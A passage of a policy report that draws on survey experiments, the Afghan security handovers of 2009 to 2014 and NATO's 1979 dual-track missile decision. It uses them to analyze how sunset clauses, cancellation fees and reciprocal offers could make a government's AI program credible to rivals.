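A public promise of restraint constrains a government only if someone punishes it for breaking the promise. The evidence that voters would do so is mixed. Jack Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved more of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out. Quek reported a similar result in 2017, but Makito Takei and Philip Paolino could not reproduce Levy's result in 2023. Yoder counts the failed replication against both earlier studies, although Takei describes it as a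 replication of Levy's alone. Yoder also doubts that hawkish voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise made to an adversary.

Other countries may be better placed to punish a broken commitment. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) surveyed 1,515 American adults in May 2024 using a scenario set in the 2030s. Some read that China had announced a massive military buildup, others that Japan had. Half of each group also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

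For China, learning of the broken commitment lowered the average by 0.40 and cut the share of people who would probably believe it by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the 5-point fall in the share could be chance. The difference between the two countries was statistically significant, which Takei attributes to people excusing an ally's behavior but blaming a rival's on its character. The test was fairly demanding, since the respondents' country was not a party to the dispute and nobody had issued a threat. The breach still mattered, but respondents remained willing to cooperate with the offending country on shared concerns.

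If people elsewhere react as Takei's respondents did, a government that broke a promise to halt its AI program would lose more trust with its rival than with its allies. That makes the promise somewhat more credible, since it was made to the rival. However, Takei measured only whether people would believe the next promise, and a government that expects its AI program to make it far stronger than everyone else may not care much about that.

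### Promises from a state that may become far stronger

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way indefinitely. They think such an advantage may be impossible, but they worry that a rival might believe it is possible and attack first.

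They call one obstacle the power-shift problem, because a promise made now has to bind a much stronger state later. Forfeiting $100 billion might deter the United States today but matter little if AI had made its economy many times larger. Foreign disapproval would matter less too, because a state that dominated the others would depend less on their cooperation.

The type-shift problem is that leaders and their aims change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may lose the next election, or may come to want dominance once it is within reach. Patell and Guest show that this can undo a promise that would otherwise work. Suppose the rival would lose 10 from a preventive war and 100 from being overpowered. The rival would then attack if it saw more than a 10 percent chance that a restrained government would turn aggressive.

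Sunk and installment costs do little to solve either problem, because an aggressive government will pay any cost that a restrained one would. In Patell and Guest's formal model, a rival decides whether to attack after seeing the stronger state's signal. Suppose a war would cost each side 10, and overpowering the rival would be worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 10 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, since it would avoid the war and gain 50 later.

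A penalty that applies only if the government uses its power against the rival never falls on the restrained government. If the penalty is 50 or more, the aggressive government also does better by holding back. The rival still cannot tell which kind of government it faces, but it no longer needs to, because both kinds hold back. A reducible cost can have the same effect if the government hands over something worth at least 50 and gets it back only by keeping its promise.

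Patell and Guest's most concrete idea for this is to keep a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American developers could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. They also discuss mechanisms that would automatically disable important military systems after a first strike. They call these ideas speculative and list problems, including that nobody knows how large the stake would have to be and that a sufficiently powerful state might take it back by force.

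They are more hopeful about ordinary circumstances, in which a rival doubts that the decisive advantage is possible or that the United States would abuse it. Such a rival might need only modest reassurance to decide against an attack.

Their analysis is a useful check on an earlier list of AI signals. CSET's 2023 report *Decoding Intentions* applied Quek's four kinds to AI:

- Tied hands: public promises to test AI models, and votes in international bodies
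- Sunk costs: licensing rules, and facilities for testing and evaluation
- Installment costs: continuing verification of AI systems, and tools that account for the use of chips in data centers
- Reducible costs: research on AI models whose workings people can interpret, and help in developing standards

Many of these measures would do little to show that a government will restrain itself. Patell and Guest point out that developers already want their models to follow instructions, so spending on this reveals little about a government's intentions. The same is probably true of spending on interpretable models, which would also be useful to an aggressive government. Chip accounting looks more promising because, even if paying for it proves nothing, the records could help a rival see whether a program had really halted.

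### What a sunset takes away, and what might replace it

None of these researchers studied an end date for an AI program. The inference that follows is the report author's, and the researchers might not agree with it.

Suppose the program in the imagined law, with its five-year sunset, also carried the four costs described at the start. The money spent on last year's training runs is gone with or without a sunset. If the government had signed the ten-year lease, it would still owe rent, but a legislature that had authorized only five years would probably sign a shorter one. The government would also prepay for only five years of electricity, unless it could resell the rest. The sunset would have its largest effect on the minister's pledge, removing most of this tied-hands cost, because nobody would break a promise if the program lapsed on the date the law had set from the beginning.

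A sunset clause does not make up for this by strongly reassuring rivals, because an aggressive government could pass the same law and renew it at the deadline. The government would be most tempted to renew if the program were close to a breakthrough, which is when the rival would most want it to end.

Off-ramps, though, partly avoid the problems that Patell and Guest describe. Patell and Guest examine whether a state would hold back after becoming overwhelmingly powerful, and a program that stops early enough never reaches that point. Annual reviews make an early stop easier than a single date five years away, because they allow a halt while both sides can still hurt each other. A sunset also gives some protection against a change of leaders, since a new government that wanted to race would need a vote to continue.

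A government could restore the signal of resolve with a penalty for cancelling, such as a fee it would owe its contractors if the program ended early or lapsed. The fee would have to be large. Cancelling a program that costs $100 billion a year would save enough to cover a $20 billion fee in about ten weeks, and Quek's results give no reason to think a small penalty would help. But a large fee would also discourage a halt that both governments wanted, or one that evaluators recommended on safety grounds. The law could waive the fee in those cases, so that the government paid only for giving up while its rival was still racing.

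With the waiver, a government tired of the program could avoid the fee by finding a safety reason to stop, which would give the rival even more cause to doubt the evaluators. The waiver would work better if people outside the government made the finding, ideally on evidence the rival could also examine.

Rules that let a government recover its assets when it cancels a program are harder to get right. If the government can sell its data centers to private companies whenever it likes, quitting becomes cheaper and a waiting rival has more reason to wait. The option to sell would reassure a rival that wanted mutual restraint, but only by making the program look more fragile. A deposit that the government gets back only if both sides stop would not help a rival that kept racing, but it would give the government a reason to keep its promise to one that had stopped.

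The prisoner's dilemma in the worked model suggests how big the deposit would need to be. If the government has the same payoffs as its rival, it gets 5 by racing while the other side holds back and 4 from mutual restraint, so the threat of losing a deposit worth more than 1 would be enough to deter it from racing. If AI progress raised the value of racing alone to 50, the deposit would have to be worth more than 46. The government would therefore have to add to the deposit as the program advanced, because a sum that was adequate in year one could be far too small by year four. It should also get the deposit back gradually over several years, because if it recovered everything as soon as it stopped, it could then restart without losing anything.

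The fee and the deposit could work together. The government would pay the fee if it quit while the rival was still racing, and lose the deposit if it kept racing after the rival quit. Both would need someone to decide whether the rival had stopped. If that decision were careless, a rival could pretend to stop and force the government to either shut down its program or lose its deposit.

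## Afghanistan: the announced withdrawal dates of 2009 to 2014

The United States and its allies announced in stages that their troops would leave Afghanistan. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that had ruled most of the country until 2001, had a great deal at stake, unlike people answering a survey. The allies also kept unusually detailed records of the war, so this is probably the best-measured case of an opponent responding to an announced withdrawal.

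### One date for several audiences

On December 1, 2009, Obama announced that he would send 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan, where about 68,000 Americans were already serving, and that American forces would begin to leave in July 2011 (Obama, 2009, *Remarks at the United States Military Academy at West Point, New York*).

The date fixed only the start of the withdrawal. Officials said in the White House's *Press Briefing on the President's West Point Speech by Senior Administration Officials* (2009), held that afternoon, that conditions on the ground would determine the withdrawal's pace and end. One of them predicted that reporters would misunderstand this more than anything else in the speech.

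The next morning, senators were confused about the July 2011 date for starting the withdrawal. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Afghanistan* (2010), the record of that month's hearings, shows that Defense Secretary Robert Gates answered "No, sir" when the chairman asked whether the date depended on conditions. Senator John McCain then asked what would happen if commanders thought that leaving would endanger the mission. Gates replied that a review in December 2010 would determine whether the withdrawal could begin on time, and that if it could not, the government would reconsider its whole strategy. By the end of the exchange, July 2011 sounded less like a deadline than a target that depended on the review.

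McCain supported the extra troops but opposed the withdrawal date, arguing that it would embolden the Taliban and discourage the Afghans who were risking their lives on the American side. A reporter at the White House briefing had raised a different objection, that the insurgents would lie low and wait. McCain's objection implies that attacks would increase, while the reporter's implies that they would decrease.

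Senator Jack Reed asked Gates about both, and pointed out that the Taliban had been growing more aggressive for years without any deadline. Gates said he would "welcome" 18 months of Taliban inactivity, because the Americans and their allies could use the time to build up the Afghan government's forces. He also doubted that a date revealed much. During the American troop increase in Iraq in 2007, he said, officials had to defend the policy in Congress practically every day, and their adversaries could see how tentative it was. A rival could similarly see how tentative an AI program was from its annual budget fights, with or without a sunset clause.

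The administration defended the date mainly as a way to get the Afghan government to take over its own security, an argument that had little to do with the Taliban. Obama argued that without a timeframe the government would feel no urgency to do so, and Gates told the senators that the United States had to "build a fire under them". In *Gates explains July 2011 milestone at Senate hearing*, Kruzel reports that Gates named two principal audiences for the date, the government in Kabul and an American public tired of war. Gates told the committee that the hard part had been to create urgency in Kabul while signaling resolve to the enemy.

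Officials tried to manage this by keeping the date flexible. The Washington Times (2009) quoted Secretary of State Hillary Clinton telling the committee, "I do not believe we have locked ourselves into leaving". But a flexible date also puts less pressure on Kabul. Afghan ministers who believed Clinton had less reason to hurry, while Taliban who doubted her still had a reason to wait. Gates later hoped to benefit from the confusion. In November 2010, he said he hoped the Taliban would take July 2011 for the end of the operation, and added that it was not (Garamone, 2010).

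### Handing over the districts

The foreign troops belonged to the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), a NATO-led coalition that had up to 140,000 soldiers in the country. In November 2009 the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai, said he wanted Afghan forces to be in charge everywhere by the end of 2014, and the allies adopted that date. In March 2011 he named the first group of districts that Afghan forces would take over. Four more groups followed, and a ceremony at the end of 2014 marked the completion of the handover.

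In each district, the government first announced that Afghan forces would take the lead. The transfer took three to twelve months, during which foreign troops stayed nearby to advise and support. Later, the foreign troops closed their bases or gave them to the Afghans. They left nearly 800 of the roughly 825 bases they had used across the country.

Officially, the handovers depended on conditions. A joint Afghan and NATO board assessed the strength of local Afghan forces, the level of violence, the state of local government and ISAF's ability to adjust. But the Afghan cabinet made the final decision, and Karzai reportedly wanted an ethnic and regional balance in the first group. NATO had also committed to finishing all five rounds by 2014, which limited how long any district could wait. Political leaders in the countries that had sent troops repeatedly called the process "irreversible".

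### What happened to the violence

Afghan forces took over security from ISAF at different times in different districts, so *Security Transitions* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021) compares districts that had been handed over with those that had not. It uses declassified military records of more than 200,000 insurgent attacks between 2008 and 2014, each with a time and a location. It combines these with quarterly surveys that NATO commissioned from local contractors, in which about 370,000 Afghans answered questions about security between 2008 and 2016.

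Fetzer and colleagues measured how violence changed after the handover in each of 377 districts and compared this with the change over the same months in districts of the same military region that had not yet been handed over. They also allowed each district its own long-run trend. The comparison would mislead if officials had picked districts where violence was already falling, but the researchers found no such decline in the months before the announcements.

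After the handover, attacks that caused casualties fell by about 9 percent, or by 13 percent without the separate trends. Roadside bombings fell by about 7 percent with or without them. (These are changes in the number of attacks plus one, a common way of handling quarters with no attacks.) The declines might only reflect Afghan units reporting fewer attacks than foreign units had, but the share of surveyed residents who said security had improved in the past six months, about 32 percent on average, rose by roughly 3 percentage points. Residents' answers about who controlled the area did not change, as one would expect if the Taliban had stopped attacking without giving up ground.

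The effect of the troops' departure was harder to measure. In a simple comparison, districts had almost the same level of violence before and after their last base closed. But commanders may have closed bases first where they expected calm, which would hide any increase the departures caused. Fetzer and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, something that influenced when bases closed but affected violence in no other way.

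Afghanistan is landlocked, which made it difficult to move equipment out. Pakistan closed the land route to its port of Karachi for part of 2011 and 2012, after an airstrike accidentally killed Pakistani soldiers, so the allies flew much of the equipment out on heavy cargo planes. Only ten places had suitable airports. Even at Torkham, on the Pakistani border, most of the base's equipment went 73 kilometers inland to Jalalabad, another 185 kilometers to Bagram, and then by air to Kuwait. Remote bases closed first, and soldiers gathered their equipment at larger ones. Fetzer and colleagues could therefore use each district's travel distance to the nearest of the ten airports to predict when its last base would close, and then see whether violence followed the predicted closures.

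The table gives their estimates for the two steps when they analyzed both together. Each column shows the separate effect of one step.

| Measure | After the handover to Afghan forces | After the last foreign base closed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that caused casualties | −19% | +95% |
| Attacks with direct fire, such as gunfire | −14% | +77% |
| Roadside bombings | −19% | +117% |
| Residents who said security had improved | +6 points | −18 points |
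| Residents who said the Taliban had grown weaker | +6 points | −21 points |

A district that went through both steps had roughly 60 percent more attacks that caused casualties than it would otherwise have had. The estimate of the rise after the bases closed is imprecise. For attacks that caused casualties, the 95 percent range runs from an increase of about 6 percent to more than a tripling, and for direct fire the range just includes no change.

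The closure dates are also rough. Fetzer and colleagues could locate and date only 170 of the 338 main bases on their list, using news reports and the photos and videos that soldiers had posted online. For districts without a dated base, they used the date of the handover ceremony in the provincial capital. They also had to assume that, after 2011, distance from a cargo airport affected violence only through the troops' departure. That would be wrong if, for example, the Taliban were moving toward towns at the time for other reasons. The estimates held up when they adjusted for distance to ordinary airports and to provincial borders, and when they allowed for fighting that moved between districts.

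### Why the Taliban might have held back

Fetzer and colleagues explain the pattern with a signaling model in which ISAF does not know whether the Taliban in a district are strong or weak compared with local Afghan forces. ISAF watches what happens after the handover and then decides whether to keep its troops in place.

Suppose ISAF thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the local Taliban are strong. If they are strong and ISAF leaves, the attacks that follow do harm worth 1. Staying prevents those attacks but is a burden worth 0.5 on the same scale. If the Taliban attack during the handover, ISAF concludes that they are strong and stays, because 0.5 is less than 1. A strong group that foresees this does better by waiting, as long as it cares more about attacks after the troops have gone than about attacks now. A weak group gains nothing by attacking in either period, so it stays quiet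 too. ISAF therefore learns nothing from a quiet handover, and it leaves because the expected harm of leaving, 0.3, is less than the burden of staying.

American officials took the quiet as good news. In July 2013 the Defense Department reported that Afghan forces had performed effectively and lost no major bases or district centers. Officials had few other ways to judge those forces, because as many as a third of Afghan troops left each year and ISAF changed its standards for rating Afghan units partway through the transition.

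The initial fall in attacks has other possible explanations. Insurgents may have found it harder to recruit when there were fewer foreign troops to fight, or Afghan forces may have been better at keeping order among their own people. Neither explains why attacks rose after the foreign troops left.

Fetzer and colleagues found little support for a more serious alternative explanation, that Afghan and foreign forces worked best together, with Afghans in the lead and ISAF behind them. In that case, violence would fall during the handover and rise when the support ended, even if the Taliban had planned nothing. But after the handover, residents did not report less misconduct by Afghan soldiers or more confidence that the army could defeat the insurgents. Foreign forces were no more likely than before to answer an attack with air support or medical evacuation, and American spending on small local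 projects did not increase. If Afghan forces had suddenly received weapons, the Taliban should have shifted from close combat toward roadside bombs, but both kinds of attack fell.

These results weaken the alternative explanation but don't rule it out, because some of the measures are noisy and Fetzer and colleagues accept that Afghan units may have had a temporary boost they could not observe. The researchers infer the Taliban's strategy from the timing of the attacks. Orders or interviews showing that commanders had decided to wait would be stronger evidence.

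The model also gives ISAF more freedom than it had. Fetzer and colleagues acknowledge that ISAF had no authority to deviate from the handover schedule, so a surge in attacks might not have kept its troops in place. They suggest the model's logic still holds if the allies were certain to leave but had not yet decided how much to invest in the Afghan forces, since a quiet district would seem to need less investment. They also cannot rule out that the Taliban held back merely to let foreign troops pack up faster.

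The quiet does not seem to have helped Afghan forces as much as Gates had hoped in 2009, although he was talking about an earlier period. The share of residents who thought the Afghan army needed full international support did not fall after the handovers, and rose by about 10 percentage points after the troops left. Congress had by then allocated $60.7 billion to those forces, but American inspectors later found "ghost" soldiers, poor training and corrupt hiring, which probably made it harder for the government to use the quiet.

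Fetzer and colleagues see the same sequence in two other withdrawals. Insurgents reduced their attacks after the Soviet Union published a timetable for leaving Afghanistan in 1988, and resumed them once Soviet troops had gone in 1989. In Iraq, violence fell as American forces handed over control and rose again around their final departure in December 2011. These are short historical sketches without the comparisons between districts, and other events contributed. For example, the Iraqi government cut funding for Sunni militias that had fought on its side. In a 2021 column for VoxEU, the four economists warned that their findings did not bode well for NATO's final withdrawal from Afghanistan that year, and the Taliban took Kabul in August.

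### How far this applies to an AI program

These data support the prediction that the Taliban would lie low better than the prediction that they would be emboldened, at least until the troops left. But the data do not measure the effect of Obama's speech. The July 2011 date applied to the whole country at once, so there were no districts without a date to compare. Fetzer and colleagues compare districts within the same region, which removes any effect the date had on the region as a whole. A simple count of attacks before and after the speech would mix the effect of the date with that of 30,000 extra troops.

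Waiting was also easy for the Taliban. Fighters who stop attacking can go home, keep their weapons and avoid being killed, and they are just as dangerous a year later. By contrast, a rival in the worked model that wanted to outlast the program had to keep spending to stay in the race. A rival AI program that really slowed down would lose ground every month as engineers left and others moved ahead. Its government would therefore be more likely to hide its progress than to pause, perhaps by keeping its best systems unreleased and publishing less. Hiding progress would sacrifice some sales and prestige, but it would do the program much less harm than stopping.

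A rival would be most tempted to look weak if the program's survival depended on how threatening the rival seemed. If the board at an annual review could recommend ending the program once the rival fell far enough behind, the rival would have the same reason to stay quiet as a strong Taliban group has in the model. Even if the end date were fixed, a rival that seemed harmless might persuade the government to keep less capacity to restart the program. Reviews that judge the program against its own goals would be harder to manipulate.

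The Taliban also had nothing to gain from mutual restraint. They wanted the foreign troops gone, and the schedule gave them that whether or not they changed their aims. They resemble a rival that waits for a program to end, so their behavior is poor evidence about a rival in a trust dilemma. It also does not show how an opponent behaves when the exit depends on the opponent's conduct, as in NATO's 1979 offer to cancel its missiles.

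Finally, Fetzer and colleagues studied a withdrawal that was already happening, whereas a sunset clause creates only the possibility of an end. Lying low is therefore a gamble. A rival that actually slowed its work in the hope that the program would lapse could lose several years of progress for nothing if the program were renewed.

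## NATO's 1979 offer to cancel its missiles

The Afghan timetable did not depend on how the Taliban behaved. In 1979, NATO adopted a program whose future was supposed to depend on the Soviet Union, much like the reciprocal trigger in the worked model. NATO planned to put new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe and offered to negotiate about them before they arrived.

The plan was a response to the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that the Soviet Union had begun to deploy in 1977. The SS-20 could reach most of Western Europe but not the American mainland. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, feared that it would separate Europe's defense from America's. An American president might hesitate to use long-range missiles in response to an attack on Europe if the Soviet Union could then destroy American cities.

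### What the ministers decided

On December 12, 1979, NATO's foreign and defense ministers agreed to deploy 572 American missiles. Of these, 108 were Pershing IIs, ballistic missiles that could hit Soviet territory from West Germany in 15 to 20 minutes. The other 464 were slower cruise missiles, which several countries would host. The first missiles would arrive at the end of 1983. In the meantime, the United States would try to negotiate with the Soviet Union to limit such missiles. The plan became known as the dual-track decision.

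In the communiqué issued after the meeting, NATO (1979) said that successful arms control could "modify the scale" of what it needed, but did not promise to cancel anything. The ministers wrote that they would examine those needs "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations", and described a commitment to deploy as the foundation for serious talks. Any limits would have to be equal for both sides and "adequately verifiable". Almost two years later, President Ronald Reagan explicitly offered to cancel all the missiles.

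The allies had argued for more than a year about how conditional the program should be. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr 2009) collects declassified American records of these arguments. British diplomats worried in 1978 that arms control would give governments an excuse not to deploy. American officials warned in an April 1979 briefing paper that some allies might make the deployment "hostage" to the talks. Two weeks before the decision, Denmark proposed a six-month postponement, during which NATO would demand a freeze on the SS-20. The Netherlands proposed building the missiles but deciding whether to deploy them after seeing what the talks achieved. David Aaron, the White House representative, replied that the administration could not ask Congress to pay for missiles that nobody had agreed to deploy.

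Under the plan that the ministers adopted, the missiles would be deployed unless the talks succeeded. The Dutch proposal would have required the allies to make a second decision before deploying any missiles if the talks failed, and each government would have faced its protesters again with no existing commitment to point to. Even under the adopted plan, Belgium reserved its consent for six months and the Netherlands for two years, so two of the five host countries could still refuse the missiles.

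The offer to negotiate also helped win consent for the missiles. Burr's documents show that American officials thought West Germany needed arms control as a "cover" for accepting them. Without the offer, there might have been no program at all, which makes it harder to argue that the offer weakened NATO.

### The protests and the zero option

Moscow at first refused to talk on these terms. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets reaffirm stand against N.A.T.O. plan* reported that, two weeks after the decision, a senior Soviet spokesman repeated that NATO had destroyed the basis for negotiations. On November 18, 1981, Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option, under which the United States would deploy none of the new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s. The two sides opened talks in Geneva on November 30.

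Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* describes two very different groups of supporters of the zero option. Schmidt and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, had lobbied for it throughout 1981, partly to calm opponents of the missiles in their own parties. In Washington, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his adviser Richard Perle liked it because they expected Moscow to refuse. A Soviet official who knew this had some reason to doubt that the offer was sincere.

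Moscow refused. It would have had to scrap missiles already in place in exchange for missiles NATO had not yet deployed. According to Geiger, it also hoped that the growing protests in Western Europe would keep the American missiles from arriving.

By 1983 more than four million West Germans had signed the Krefeld Appeal, which asked their government to withdraw its consent to the missiles. That fall more than a million people demonstrated across the country, and some of them formed a human chain about 108 kilometers long between Ulm and Stuttgart, according to Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues in *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement*. Schmidt's government had fallen in 1982, partly because his own party had turned against the missiles.

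Schmidt had always insisted that West Germany must not be the only host, but his successor, Helmut Kohl, told Reagan that West Germany would accept its missiles even if every other European country backed out. Kohl won an election in March 1983, although Becker-Schaum and colleagues cite a journalist's view at the time that voters cared more about the economy. Kohl's government also urged Washington to look flexible, and during 1983 the United States offered several interim deals that would have allowed some missiles to remain.

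Some supporters of the missiles opposed any further delay. The Heritage Foundation's *Missiles in Europe* (October 1983), a paper from a conservative Washington think tank, argued that postponement would reward Soviet stubbornness and give Moscow a veto over NATO's plans. A delay would also have removed Moscow's incentive to make a deal.

On November 22, 1983, West Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, reaffirmed the deployment after a 23-hour debate. The first Pershing IIs arrived a few hours later. The Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks the next day.

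### Whether Moscow was waiting

American officials had predicted the Soviet strategy before NATO made its decision. In August 1979 a State Department analyst estimated that Moscow would use arms control proposals to rally West European opposition and head off the deployment, or at least delay it. By early 1983 another American government paper, the Reagan Library's *Soviet Public Diplomacy on INF* (1983), had concluded that Moscow wanted to stop the deployment entirely and would not be satisfied with fewer missiles or a later date. (INF stands for intermediate-range nuclear forces, the class of weapons that both sides were negotiating about.)

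The CIA (1983) reported that the Soviet Union was using propaganda and covert activities to promote the peace movement, mostly in the countries that would host the missiles, especially West Germany. Moscow also threatened to end a freeze on its SS-20s and to develop new missiles. These reports came from agencies whose job was to look for Soviet interference, but another CIA assessment was fairly restrained, concluding that the movement had its roots in Western Europe and that Moscow helped it mobilize quickly.

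Soviet records show less confidence than the American reports suggest. The minutes of the Politburo of the CC CPSU (1983), the Communist Party's top decision-making body, cover a meeting on May 31, 1983, about six months before the missiles arrived. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, wanted to mobilize public opinion in Western Europe and America against them. But Prime Minister Nikolai Tikhonov said, "Missiles, of course, they will place in Western Europe." Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko said many Western countries were ready for the deployment. He favored merging the Geneva talks with those on long-range weapons, which he thought would give Moscow a break. Mikhail Gorbachev, who would sign a treaty on the missiles four years later, said they could not wait and had to act.

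The minutes are a rough draft from a single meeting, held after Kohl had won his election. Soviet leaders may well have been more hopeful in 1981 and 1982, when Schmidt's party was turning against him. Still, the minutes show that the leaders kept encouraging the protests even when at least some of them expected the protests to fail. Nobody at the meeting suggested accepting the zero option.

The Soviet Union campaigned in public instead of lying low as the Taliban did, and according to the Heritage Foundation it had tripled its SS-20s since 1979. It had little reason to look harmless, because NATO had linked the program to the number of Soviet missiles, which Western governments could count. It had more to gain from looking reasonable to voters and members of parliament in the host countries, who could stop the deployment.

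The protests could make waiting attractive to Moscow. Suppose that keeping the new missiles out of Europe was worth 50 to Moscow and that scrapping its own meant a loss of 30. Accepting the zero option would then bring a net gain of 20. If Moscow thought the protesters had a 50 percent chance of stopping the deployment, refusing would bring an expected gain of 25. If the offer had expired when the first missile arrived, accepting would have been the better choice unless Moscow put the protesters' chances above 40 percent.

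But the offer stayed open, so Moscow could refuse, see whether the protests worked, and accept later if they failed. Even a small chance of success made waiting worthwhile, as long as Moscow did not mind a few years under the new missiles or the risk of harder terms. The terms did become harder, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 957 shorter-range missiles that Reagan's 1981 proposal had not covered.

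The Soviet Union had reason to wait mainly because the first missiles would not be deployed until four years after NATO's decision, and because it could see that host governments might give way. NATO's offer added the option of settling later. Without the offer, the missiles would have taken just as long to arrive, and the protests might have been larger because governments could not have said they were trying to negotiate.

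### What changed once the missiles arrived

The Soviet walkout did not slow the deployment. Half of the Pershing IIs were in place by the end of 1984 and all of them by the fall of 1986. Since the missiles would keep arriving unless the two sides reached an agreement, Moscow gained nothing by staying away from the talks. Moscow had underestimated NATO's ability to hold together, according to *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), a collection of archive-based histories. The Soviet Union's own alliance was also under strain. Erich Honecker, the East German leader, cautiously distanced himself from plans to station more Soviet missiles in his country because he depended on West German loans and trade.

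The talks resumed in March 1985, the same month that Gorbachev became Soviet leader, so he cannot have been responsible for restarting them. In January 1986 he proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons in stages, starting with medium-range missiles in Europe and half of the long-range weapons on each side. At a summit in Reykjavik that October, he agreed to leave British and French weapons out of the count, which removed one of the main obstacles. But he insisted on a package that would also limit Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for missile defenses partly based in space. Reagan refused, and on February 28, 1987, Gorbachev dropped the link to SDI.

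Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

By the time Moscow was ready to accept, some NATO governments no longer wanted to give up the missiles. Britain had always cared more about getting them than about trading them away, and Oliver Barton, in the collection by Gassert and colleagues, describes arms control as "the price, not the prize" for the British. In February 1987 the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told Genscher that he had reservations about the zero option but that NATO could not reject it while the 1979 decision stood. Kohl was also unhappy, because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had much larger conventional forces, but both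 governments accepted the zero option.

NATO's 1979 offer is good evidence that a reciprocal offer can bind the state that makes it. NATO's leaders had told their voters for years that they were deploying the missiles only because the Soviet Union would not remove its own. Once the Soviet Union agreed to remove them, NATO's leaders could not easily keep theirs, whatever Weinberger and Perle had intended in 1981. Public opposition, which had nearly stopped the deployment, also made it hard for governments to break the promise.

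NATO's persistence also frightened Moscow. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that in 1983 some leaders feared a Western first strike, to varying degrees. Politburo-level officials warned that NATO's exercises that fall could lead to war. These fears were not only about the new missiles, since the KGB had already made detecting an attack its main objective in 1981. The 1979 decision may have done harm even earlier. According to a Russian history cited by Burr, some officials in Moscow felt after the decision that they had nothing left to lose by invading Afghanistan, and the invasion began later that month. NATO's offer to negotiate evidently did little to reassure them.

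### Why the Soviet Union signed

Historians disagree about which of three causes mattered most: the deployed missiles, Gorbachev's policies or the peace movements.

The argument that the missiles led to the treaty rests on timing and on Gorbachev's own words. Moscow rejected the zero option before the American missiles were deployed and accepted it afterward. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told his advisers that the Pershing II was "a gun pressed to our temple", and he later wrote that the treaty had removed it. American specialists doubted that the missile could do what Moscow feared, but Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, never believed them. The United States also could hardly have traded away missiles it had failed to deploy.

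The missiles did not lead to a treaty while Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, were in power. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had made Moscow less willing to compromise, the opposite of what Washington intended.

Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, in a chapter of the collection by Gassert and colleagues, put more weight on changes inside the Soviet Union. Gorbachev thought the arms race was dangerous and ruining the economy. Soviet military planners had realized by the mid-1970s that a nuclear war in Europe would cancel out their advantage in conventional forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had his own experts draft the plan that Gorbachev announced in January 1986. They doubted the Americans would accept it, but if the Americans did, the Soviet Union would keep its conventional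 advantage.

Gorbachev's decision in February 1987 to drop the link to SDI also had little to do with the Pershing II. Soviet scientists had persuaded him that SDI was unlikely to work. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that he had to sign a treaty on medium-range missiles first if he wanted one on long-range weapons before Reagan left office. Savranskaya and Blanton also think that two summits had made the United States seem less threatening. Gorbachev then overrode his generals and agreed to give up the SS-23, a new missile they particularly valued. Fear of the Pershing II could explain why he wanted a deal, but hardly why he conceded so much.

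The peace movements failed to stop the missiles, but they helped to shape the offer. Burr's records show that in November 1979 a Dutch ambassador, whose government was under great pressure from activists, raised the idea of a "zero deployment". Schmidt and Genscher then promoted it to answer their own critics. Some historians also credit American campaigners with pushing Reagan toward disarmament, while others in the collection by Gassert and colleagues are more cautious. If Geiger is right that Moscow hoped the protests would succeed, the protests may also have delayed Soviet acceptance of the offer.

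Deployment reduced Moscow's chance of getting rid of NATO's missiles without giving anything up almost to zero. In the numerical example, that is enough to make Moscow settle if it puts the loss from scrapping its own missiles at 30, but not at 60, because accepting would then leave it 10 worse off. Andropov and Chernenko behaved as though the loss was high, and Gorbachev as though it was much lower. Most plausibly, deployment gave the United States something to trade, but it took a change of Soviet leadership to make the trade. A government that copied NATO's approach should therefore not expect a rival to settle as soon as the program proves durable.

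### What an AI program could copy

NATO's offer to cancel depended on Soviet conduct, deployment would go ahead if the two sides reached no agreement, and inspectors could count the missiles. Few other programs have combined these features.

A legislature could easily make an AI program depend on what a rival does, for example by offering to stop building data centers if the other country stopped too and leaving the terms to negotiators. But NATO had the advantage of facing one opponent, and the treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. By the 2010s both Washington and Moscow saw it as a handicap against countries such as China that were free to build these missiles. The United States, which had accused Russia since 2014 of violating the treaty, withdrew in August 2019. An AI agreement between two countries would face the same objection once a third came close to catching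 up.

NATO's default of going ahead would be the most useful feature to copy against a rival that hoped to outlast the program. The program's funding law could release money for each stage automatically unless the government certified that the rival had accepted limits. Under the imagined law, by contrast, the program ends after five years if the legislature is deadlocked. A later legislature could repeal automatic funding, just as the Bundestag could have voted against deployment in November 1983, so the rival would still have a reason to encourage domestic opponents. It would have less reason to wait if the terms became stricter after each stage, because it could no longer refuse now and take the same deal later.

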